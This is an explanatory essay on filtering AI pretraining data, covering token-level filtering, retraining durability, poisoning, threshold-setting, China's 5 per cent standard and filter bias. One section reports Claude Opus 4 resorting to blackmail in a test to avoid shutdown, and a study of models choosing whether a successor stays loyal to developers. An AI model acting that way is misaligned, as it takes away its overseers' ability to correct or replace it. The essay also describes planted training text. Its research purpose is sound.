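### Removing words instead of documents

If an article about a hydroponic farm mentions that clean water lowers the risk of *E. coli*, a document filter for medicine has to keep or delete the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead remove only the medical words and train on the rest. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real ability with weapons.

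Labelling single words is hard because a word like "virus" might belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns. Claude described each pattern and picked out the medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical patterns, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of each token, then ran the classifier over the whole corpus. In one version of the method, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

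Removing tokens made the models as bad at predicting medical papers as removing documents did, but it did less damage to their predictions of biology papers, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. The advantage grew with model size. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one incorrectly wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

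That answer shows why refusals still matter, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may give confident nonsense. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents distinguished poorly between them, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

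This looks like the opposite of Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that medical words are unfamiliar to a model that has never trained on them, so it only has to learn to refuse when the words are strange. Abuse mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a model can't recognise it in the same way. However, Rathi and Radford's filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't teach them to refuse questions about one and discuss the other.

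### How durable is the ignorance?

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in and measured how much medical text would undo each method. They counted a method as undone when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
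| Removing documents | 100,000 |
| Removing documents, then "unlearning" after pre-training | 150,000 |
| Removing tokens | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pre-training | 2,090,000 |

The suppression in the last row uses some of the deleted documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the software takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents. This made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone, with little effect on its general ability. Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model trained on.

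A hundred thousand tokens is also far fewer than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted, but the figures can't be compared directly. The two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, which wouldn't help it answer hard questions about viruses. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also much larger.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge based on the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that in a short attack, rewriting a model's parameters in a mathematically equivalent form could nearly erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage. The original finding that the filtered models lack the knowledge still stands, but a developer shouldn't assume that missing knowledge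 is slow to restore.

### What developers have tried

Anthropic has tested filtering on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model on what remained. The filtered model scored 30.8 per cent on WMDP, against 33.7 per cent for an unfiltered model, a difference of about three questions in every hundred. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because the lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model did not do significantly worse on general knowledge, code or prose.

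Chen and colleagues' results suggest that testing classifiers on invented examples can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, was the best of their classifiers at sorting documents invented by a language model. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried using it to recheck pages that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the invented documents.

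Filtering also removes knowledge that some users need, such as virology for a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because serving both the laboratory and the public would mean training two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, describes building removable compartments into the model instead. When the model trains on virology papers, most of the learning goes into a virology compartment, which the developer can later delete or leave in place. One training run with four compartments therefore yields 16 possible versions of the model.

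In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering, and much better when only some of the dangerous text had labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method. But Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

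Some developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, already leave out dangerous classes of data. Evo 2's training data, for example, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether the findings from text apply to such models.

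### How much can a filter miss?

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of mistakes by flipping some of their classifier's labels. When the classifier was accurate to begin with, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less and less. Friedrich and colleagues' curve for unsafe images has a similar shape.

A curator with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, this worked better with larger models because they learned enough from the remaining data. It still made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

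Larger models might also learn more from whatever the filter misses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that sufficiently large models could extract useful information from very noisy data. This ability helps when the noise is spam, but it could also let a model learn from a handful of dangerous pages among billions of harmless ones, a possibility Rathi and Radford raise themselves. So far the evidence suggests otherwise, since filtering became more effective with model size in both their experiments and Roland and colleagues'. But those experiments only went up to 5 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence that a very large model can safely train on what the filter misses.

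### Text about misbehaving AI

In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being taken offline. The company now thinks the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Researchers call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment. A model continuing a conversation as "an AI assistant" draws on its training text about AI assistants, much of which is about machines that lie or seize power.

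*Alignment Pretraining* describes a controlled test with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first trained on ordinary data. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and menacing non-human characters such as HAL 9000, replacing 9.3 per cent of the pre-training data. The third and fourth trained on ordinary data plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

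The models then chose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first results column but not those in the second.

| Training data | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
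| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They had no effect in the second column. The 51 per cent in the first column could reflect confusion as easily as malice, since a model choosing at random would score 50 per cent. After identical post-training, the model with added bad examples made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one, which is similar to Li and colleagues' result with 4chan. However, adding bad examples only near the end of training did leave a lasting increase in bad choices.

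The researchers trained each model once, and choosing between two written options is very different from committing blackmail. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that it was still "pretty hypothetical".

The main objection to removing this text is that much of it is criticism of AI. A blocklist broad enough to flag 9.3 per cent of a corpus would probably catch a newspaper's investigation of a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, and a model trained without such reports would have less information to give a user who asked whether to trust it. AI companies also have an interest in how their products are portrayed. Futurism's *Blame Game* complains that Anthropic was in effect blaming humanity's journalism, fiction and speculation for its model's behaviour. *The Alignment Community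 is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues more broadly that the same filters can suppress facts or viewpoints, and that filtering a public dataset can affect models whose developers reuse the data without knowing what is missing.

The experiment gives curators little reason to accept that drawback, since good examples worked without any filtering. A narrower filter is easier to defend. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that developers might still remove detailed accounts of how they monitor a model's reasoning, and Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe effective strategies for misbehaviour. Filtering has a better chance of working here because the targets are specific facts. But outside researchers who want a model's help in checking a developer's safeguards would need the same papers.

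### Planted text

People sometimes plant harmful text in a corpus to change how models behave. Even a small amount can have an effect, and filters for toxicity or dangerous knowledge may not catch it because the text can appear harmless.

Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. For planted text, the number may matter more. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues which argued that a successful attack may need a nearly constant number of documents, however large the corpus. If so, doubling a corpus with clean text would halve the share of planted documents without making the model safer.

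Halder and colleagues studied a different effect, the damage that corrupted text does to a model's general quality. In the language models they trained, this roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the share of corrupted text, Δ the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. To explain the exponent a, they analysed a much simpler statistical model and found that it depends on how much data there is relative to the number of quantities the model has to learn. If that ratio stays fixed, a = q/(q + 2), and if data is abundant, a = 2 − 2/q, where q is higher when extreme examples are rarer.

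With q = 4, these exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the corrupted share to a tenth reduces the damage about fivefold in the first case and about thirtyfold in the second. The benefit of removing most of the corrupted text therefore depends heavily on the conditions. The link from the simple model to real language models is still a hypothesis. It is also unclear from the theory whether a targeted attack depends on the number of corrupted texts or on their share of the corpus. Such an attack could change one behaviour while leaving general quality almost untouched, so a low contamination rate is poor evidence that a corpus is free of effective planted text.

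## How should an acceptable level of harmful data be set?

When Friedrich and colleagues removed from a large collection 96,000 images that a classifier had flagged as unsafe, a model's unsafe output fell by four percentage points. Even if a larger study confirmed that figure, a curator would still have to decide whether the drop justifies deleting the images, including any flagged by mistake. Experiments can measure what each level of contamination does to a model, but choosing a level also requires judging how bad each outcome would be.

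### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists must make such judgements. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. The claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Since the seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, Rudner concluded that ethical judgements are part of scientific work itself. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously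 asked themselves that question.

Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Filtering carries this risk for every document in the corpus, because the filter either accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the document is harmful.

Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) rejected Rudner's first premise. Jeffrey argued that a scientist should only state how probable a hypothesis is, and that the people who will act on it should decide whether that is probable enough. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child may want more certainty, while a vet treating a pet monkey might go ahead. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't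 solve this, because it is too strict for people with less at stake.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that stating that the probability is 0.9 already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but conceded that the objection was weighty. He also admitted that his account doesn't look much like real science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

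### Can a curator just report probabilities?

A curator who scores documents instead of deleting them roughly follows Jeffrey's recommendation, because each developer can then choose its own threshold, as the doctor and the vet do. The developer still has to decide whether to use each document at all. Jeffrey pointed out that a gambler can adjust a stake to match his confidence, but someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". A developer has slightly more freedom than the skater, because it can train on a doubtful document once and on better ones several times.

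The developer also decides on behalf of many users. A hospital, a primary school and a crime novelist may all use the same model, and no single decision about the corpus will suit all three. Roland and colleagues' removable compartments would restore some choice, but only for subjects the developer had separated in advance.

Even a curator who only publishes scores depends on earlier value judgements. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives an example from research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, which became central to how regulators set limits. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and found a different number of tumours each time. In the 1990 examination, which the paper industry requested, seven experts disagreed and settled the matter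 by majority vote. Their result led Maine to relax its limit. Calling every borderline slide healthy puts the public at more risk, while calling every one cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Someone who receives only the final tumour rate can't undo either choice.

People who label examples for a toxicity classifier are in the same position as the pathologists. In the DICES dataset, a rating counted as unsafe if the rater ticked even one concern. Requiring two ticks would have produced fewer unsafe labels from the same answers, and a classifier trained on those labels would give lower scores. Someone using the classifier can choose a score threshold but can't change the rule used to label its training data.

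Other philosophers have applied the argument directly to classifiers. *On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) argues that software for predicting whether offenders will reoffend is value-laden because its design involves trade-offs. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) argues that training a classifier involves a value judgement, because training reduces total error and someone must decide how much each kind of error counts. In Karaca's example, a cautious bank treats lending to a bad customer as worse than refusing a good one, and a bolder bank does the reverse. The two banks end up with different classifiers even if they train on the same records.

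But a curator doesn't have to build the costs into the classifier. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends training two common kinds of classifier on the examples as they are, and considering the costs only when using the resulting probabilities to make decisions. This is close to Jeffrey's division of labour, and it weakens Karaca's argument. It doesn't answer Douglas, because somebody still has to label the examples. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, also finds some of the philosophical arguments too hasty, but agrees that building a real system involves value judgements.

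### A rule for the threshold

Simple arithmetic gives a threshold from the probability p that a document is harmful, the cost C_R of wrongly removing a harmless document, and the cost C_K of wrongly keeping a harmful one. For now, this assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.

Removing the document is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p)C_R. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of keeping it is pC_K. Removal is the better choice when

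pC_K > (1 − p)C_R

which rearranges to

p > C_R / (C_R + C_K)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly keeping a document is nine times worse than wrongly deleting it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the nurse's page is pornographic. A curator who thinks the mistakes are equally bad keeps the page, while one who thinks wrongly keeping it is nine times worse deletes it, although both agree that it is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank can sensibly block even when it is most likely legitimate.

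Many classifiers use a decision threshold of 0.5 unless someone changes it. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation for the popular free software library scikit-learn, warns that this default is "most likely not optimal" for its example, in which lending to a bad customer costs more than refusing a good one. A curator who keeps the default treats missing harmful data and removing harmless data as equally bad, perhaps without realising it.

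The rule also shows how a threshold weighs the two kinds of error. If the scores are true probabilities of harm, a curator who uses a threshold t treats keeping a harmful document as (1 − t)/t times as bad as removing a harmless one. Longpre and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.3. A threshold of 0.9 treats removing a harmless document as nine times as bad as keeping a harmful one, while 0.3 treats keeping a harmful document as slightly more than twice as bad as removing a harmless one. In the invented corpus of a million documents, moving from the middle to the strict setting removed 28 harmless documents for each extra harmful one. That is worthwhile only if keeping one harmful document does more damage than losing 28 harmless ones.

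A classifier's scores often aren't true probabilities, however. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and then runs it on a corpus where only a share b of documents is harmful. Elkan proves how to correct for this. If s is the classifier's score, the corrected probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

When 2 per cent of the corpus is harmful, a document with a score of 0.9 has only about a 16 per cent chance of being harmful. It would need a score of 0.98 to be as likely harmful as harmless. A curator who thinks that deleting a harmless document is as bad as keeping a harmful one, and so uses a threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected scores, would delete far too much. The correction also assumes that the harmful documents in the corpus resemble the harmful training examples. Chen and colleagues suspected that the invented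 documents they used to test their classifiers did not meet this assumption.

### What the rule hides

The rule treats the harm from each mistake as a single number, although different people bear it. If a filter wrongly deletes the nurse's page, people who later ask a chatbot about condoms get a worse answer, probably without learning why. If it keeps a page of abuse, the harm falls on the people the model insults and partly on the developer, through bad publicity. A developer that counts only its own losses will hardly notice wrong removals. If wrongly keeping a document harms the developer 99 times as much as wrongly removing one, the developer will delete anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. If the harm to everyone were counted, the ratio might be nine and the right threshold 10 per cent.

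Karaca's example has the same gap. The bank sets its costs according to how much financial risk it wants to take, so they don't include the harm to good customers it refuses.

The rule also treats each document separately, but how much harm a document does depends on the rest of the corpus. If forty websites carry the same recipe for a poison, deleting one copy achieves almost nothing unless the other thirty-nine are deleted too. Similarly, the fortieth copy of a leaflet on contraception adds little, but the only such leaflet in a language with few speakers may be very valuable. A curator therefore can't judge the effect of keeping a document without knowing which others will be kept.

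The assumption that correct removals cost nothing can fail too. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less abusive text were worse at recognising abuse, so even a correct removal can have a cost. If this cost is C_H, the rule becomes

p > C_R / (C_R + C_K − C_H)

With C_R at 1, C_K at 9 and C_H at 5, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If removing a harmful document does as much harm as keeping it, the threshold reaches 1 and the curator should delete nothing. Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan suggests that this may be true of some abusive text, at least for a developer who steers the model afterwards.

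### Prohibitions, ceilings and reasonable reduction

Because documents affect one another, a curator also needs some limit for the corpus as a whole. For images of child sexual abuse, the limit is an absolute prohibition. Under the rule, keeping one is so harmful that the threshold falls almost to zero. A threshold of exactly zero would force the curator to delete nearly every image, since nearly every image has some tiny chance of being illegal. In practice, curators can only remove what the best available tools find, which may not be everything, as LAION-5B showed. When Amazon removed about 250 harmless images for each confirmed abuse image, it acted as if keeping one abuse image were at least 250 times as bad as losing a harmless one, and few people would object to that.

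A numerical ceiling permits harmful material up to a stated share of the data. Outsiders can check it, and it applies equally to every developer. But it gives developers already below it no reason to improve, and people may assume that data below it is safe.

Toxicologists have long argued about whether safe levels exist. As Douglas explains, they generally assume that a poison does nothing below some dose, which allows regulators to set a safe limit. Radiation has no such dose, because a single hit can produce a cell that becomes cancerous. For chemicals that damage DNA in a similar way, American regulators instead choose an acceptable lifetime risk of cancer, one in a million. Dioxin seems to promote cancers without starting them, and scientists disagreed about which approach suited it. In one dioxin study, rats on the lowest dose showed no significant increase in cancer, but with only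 50 rats at each dose the study couldn't have detected an increase of one percentage point. A dose that appears safe may therefore have effects too small for the study to detect.

Friedrich and colleagues' results show no sign of a harmless dose of unsafe images, which makes these images look more like radiation than an ordinary poison. A limit on them would then mean accepting some risk. However, the experiment was small enough that it could have missed a harmless dose well below 1 per cent.

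The third kind of limit sets no number and instead requires a developer to keep reducing harmful content until the next reduction would cost more than it is worth. British workplace safety law takes this approach, requiring employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In filtering, this rule becomes stricter as classifiers improve, because a better classifier removes more harmful text at the same cost. But outsiders have trouble disputing a developer's claim to have done enough, because usually only the developer knows the costs.

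### China's 5 per cent ceiling

China has adopted a ceiling on harmful data through a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers generative AI services offered to the public, especially those that could shape public opinion. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

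Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection, and may not train on data from a source that exceeds 5 per cent. A source can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. The company must still filter all the data from sources that pass.

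An appendix describes how to test the results, with separate tests for each medium, such as text or images.

| What the company or assessor checks | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | None given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items per medium | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
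| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The standard doesn't explain why the required pass rate is higher when software checks the data than when people do. Perhaps the drafters expected software to miss more harmful data. The 90 per cent requirement doesn't allow one ordinary answer in ten to be harmful, because it applies to test questions chosen to cover all the listed risks.

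The last row limits false positives. The questions that a model should answer include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss them. The filtering rules set no such limit. A company that is unsure about a page can delete it without affecting its test results, which encourages it to disregard wrong removals.

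### What counts as illegal and unhealthy

The standard lists 31 risks, 29 of which count towards the 5 per cent. Its first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes political content such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Another group covers discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation. The rest concern commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets, and violations of individual rights, such as privacy and reputation.

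The filtering keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies must update it at least once a week, so what counts as unacceptable text in practice can change quickly.

The ceiling gives all 29 risks equal weight. Suppose a company samples 1,000 articles from a foreign newspaper's website and judges that 60 of them harm China's national image. At 6 per cent, the site is over the limit, so the company can't use any of it, including the football results. But a forum where 4 per cent of the posts are pornographic is under the limit, so the company can collect it and filter out the pornography. Two corpora with the same total percentage may therefore contain very different amounts of any particular harm.

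Some of the standard's other requirements are stricter. If a spot check finds any illegal or unhealthy content in examples that people have labelled to teach a model a task, the company must discard the whole batch. Using personal data generally requires the person's consent, and the data fails the test if even one sampled item lacks consent or another legal basis. The standard sets no numerical limit on inaccurate answers and only requires technical measures to reduce them.

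### Does any evidence support 5 per cent?

The clause that sets the 5 per cent limit gives no reason for it, and experiments on contaminated data don't supply one. On Friedrich and colleagues' curve, about 84 per cent of the possible rise in unsafe output has occurred by 5 per cent contamination, and nothing changes abruptly at that point. Li and colleagues tested no contamination levels between zero and 5 per cent. Neither group tested the effect of text that harms a country's image.

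Those experiments also measured the harmful share of the data a model trains on, whereas the 5 per cent limit applies before filtering. If a source is 5 per cent harmful and a filter catches 90 per cent of that, only about 0.5 per cent of what remains is harmful. The source limit therefore makes more sense as a quick first check, which spares companies from cleaning the worst websites. The limit on the training data itself is the 4 per cent that the manual test allows, and the standard doesn't justify that number either.

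The ceiling might exclude little of the ordinary web. Mendu and colleagues audited Common Crawl and classed 4.1 per cent of its pages as toxic, which is below the ceiling. However, their categories overlap only partly with the Chinese ones, and a company that counted every copyrighted page as an infringement would get a far higher figure.

The manual test is precise enough to enforce its limit. In a random sample of 4,000 items, a result of 4 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. But the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including no examples of a kind of rare content that occurs once in 100,000 items. The checks on individual sources could be much weaker, because the standard sets no minimum sample for them. A company that checked 100 pages from a website where 8 per cent were unacceptable would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding five or fewer and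 approving the site.

Rudner noted that the 5 per cent level of significance, which many scientists use to decide whether a result could be due to chance, had also become standard without a rigorous theoretical justification. A conventional number can still be useful. No experiment shows that a speed limit should be 50 rather than 48, but drivers and police benefit from having a definite figure. This benefit depends on someone enforcing the limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in the introduction to its English translation of the Standardization Administration of China document that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

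### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions filtering but sets no limit on harmful data. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists filtering and cleaning training data among the examples of safety measures that "may be appropriate", along with changing a model's behaviour and giving users access in stages.

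The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* specifies that the safety rules cover only models that the law classes as posing a systemic risk. Before releasing these models, developers must decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, developers must reduce them, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also names filtering as one way to do so.

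The European limit therefore applies to the risk from the model, whereas the Chinese standard limits both the data and the model's answers. A developer could sign the code, leave its corpus unfiltered and rely on refusals and output classifiers, provided it judged the remaining risk acceptable. This flexibility is partly justified because filtering seems to work better against dangerous facts than against rudeness. But under the code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and judge whether their models meet them. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks.

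## Whose writing do the filters remove?

A filter can meet a limit on harmful data and still remove harmless documents unevenly. It might wrongly remove one in a hundred harmless documents overall, but one in ten of those written by some group and hardly any of the rest. Since 2021, researchers have looked for such differences by running filters on text whose authors or subjects they could at least roughly identify.

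A filter can remove much of the text written by a group but little of the text about it, or the reverse. A Black teenager's post about basketball is text by a Black author, while a newspaper report of a same-sex wedding is text about gay people, whoever wrote it. A corpus can also misrepresent a group even if no text is removed, for example if most of what it contains about them is pornography.

### C4's word list

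C4's list of banned words began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggested queries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8 per cent. Those documents held 21 per cent of the text, so on average they were more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

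Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics, and the nurse's condom leaflet would probably fall into one of these. Some of the other 69 per cent may still have been harmful, since a document with political vocabulary can be a racist rant.

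To find out which people the removed text was about, the researchers searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated for each

PMI = log( P(removed | term appears) / P(removed) )

Each term's score is zero when the term makes no difference to whether C4's blocklist removes a page, and it rises as pages containing the term become more likely to be removed. Terms for sexual orientation scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity. They included "heterosexual", so the blocklist may catch discussion of sexuality in general rather than of gay people in particular. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents. Of those that mentioned "lesbian", 22 per cent were inoffensive or non-sexual, and of those that mentioned "gay", 36 per cent were. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, but most of it seems to have been the kind of text that C4's developers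 wanted to remove.

Dodge and colleagues used dialect as a clue to which group a text came from. Their tool estimates which variety of English a text most resembles, and was trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to US census data on race. The word list removed 42 per cent of the documents labelled African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2 per cent of those labelled White-aligned. In the finished corpus, the tool labelled 97.8 per cent of documents White-aligned and 0.07 per cent African American English.

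Those are the most dramatic figures in the early audits, and they depend entirely on the dialect tool, which later researchers checked by hand.

### School newspapers and personal websites

Quality filters usually remove far more text than harm filters do. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3, which gives higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, articles popular on Reddit, or books. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, then compared the average scores of 968 schools with data on the schools and their surroundings.

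Larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor had a modest effect when the others stayed the same. Doubling local home values, for instance, went with a rise of one percentage point. But the effects add up. One school might be in an entirely rural county where 20 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another might have four times as many pupils and be in an entirely urban county where 70 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The researchers' model predicts that the second school would score about 14 points higher, with half of that gap coming from the difference between rural and urban location.

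All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and the comparison between schools did not control for what the students wrote about. Rural schools may therefore score lower partly because their students write more about school events and less about national politics. All the newspapers used the same website template, so the sample also leaves out schools too poor to have a website and those rich enough to build their own. Accuracy doesn't explain the scores, since the filter scored professional news articles from reliable and unreliable outlets about the same.

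GPT-3's developers used the scores to set each page's chance of entering the corpus, so a low score made a student's article less likely to be included but didn't rule it out.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) identified website authors' characteristics more directly, from what the authors wrote about themselves. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and location, and tested ten filters on another page from each site.

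Most of the simulated filters removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, so a group that lost more than 10 per cent did worse than average. A copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33 per cent of the pages of self-described home inspectors and 24 per cent of those of "realtors". A filter that favoured text like Wikipedia removed about 20 per cent of the pages of people who described themselves as "momma". Correspondents and game developers presumably lost few pages, since they were among the groups whose pages most often reached the top tenth.

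Some results suggest that filters don't simply favour the powerful. All ten filters tended to keep individuals' pages more often than organisations', and a country's wealth had no significant relation to its scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on the quality filters, but only slightly. Most of the differences were related to subject matter. Estate agents, for example, aren't a marginalised group, and removing some of their listings probably does little harm.

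The geographical pattern is more worrying because people lose pages even when they write in English. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. These filters sometimes misclassify English that contains unfamiliar names of people and places, and they give lower scores to pages that mix English with another language. Pages associated with Asia scored lowest on all four language filters, even after Lucy and colleagues allowed for topic and length. The true losses may be larger, because the researchers had already dropped pages that one of these filters rated as less than 50 per cent likely to be English.

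Web pages from countries such as India and Nigeria may be scarce even before anyone filters them. Dodge and colleagues estimated that C4 had only 3.4 per cent as many pages hosted in India as in the United States, and 0.03 per cent as many hosted in Nigeria. These figures exaggerate the gap because many websites are hosted abroad, but both countries have tens of millions of English speakers.

Lucy and colleagues add that exclusion isn't always a loss to the author, because some people would rather AI companies didn't train on their writing.

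### African American English in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied Dodge and colleagues' dialect tool to twelve open corpora. They call the dialect African American Language. The table shows some of their results.

| Corpus | Documents labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
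| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

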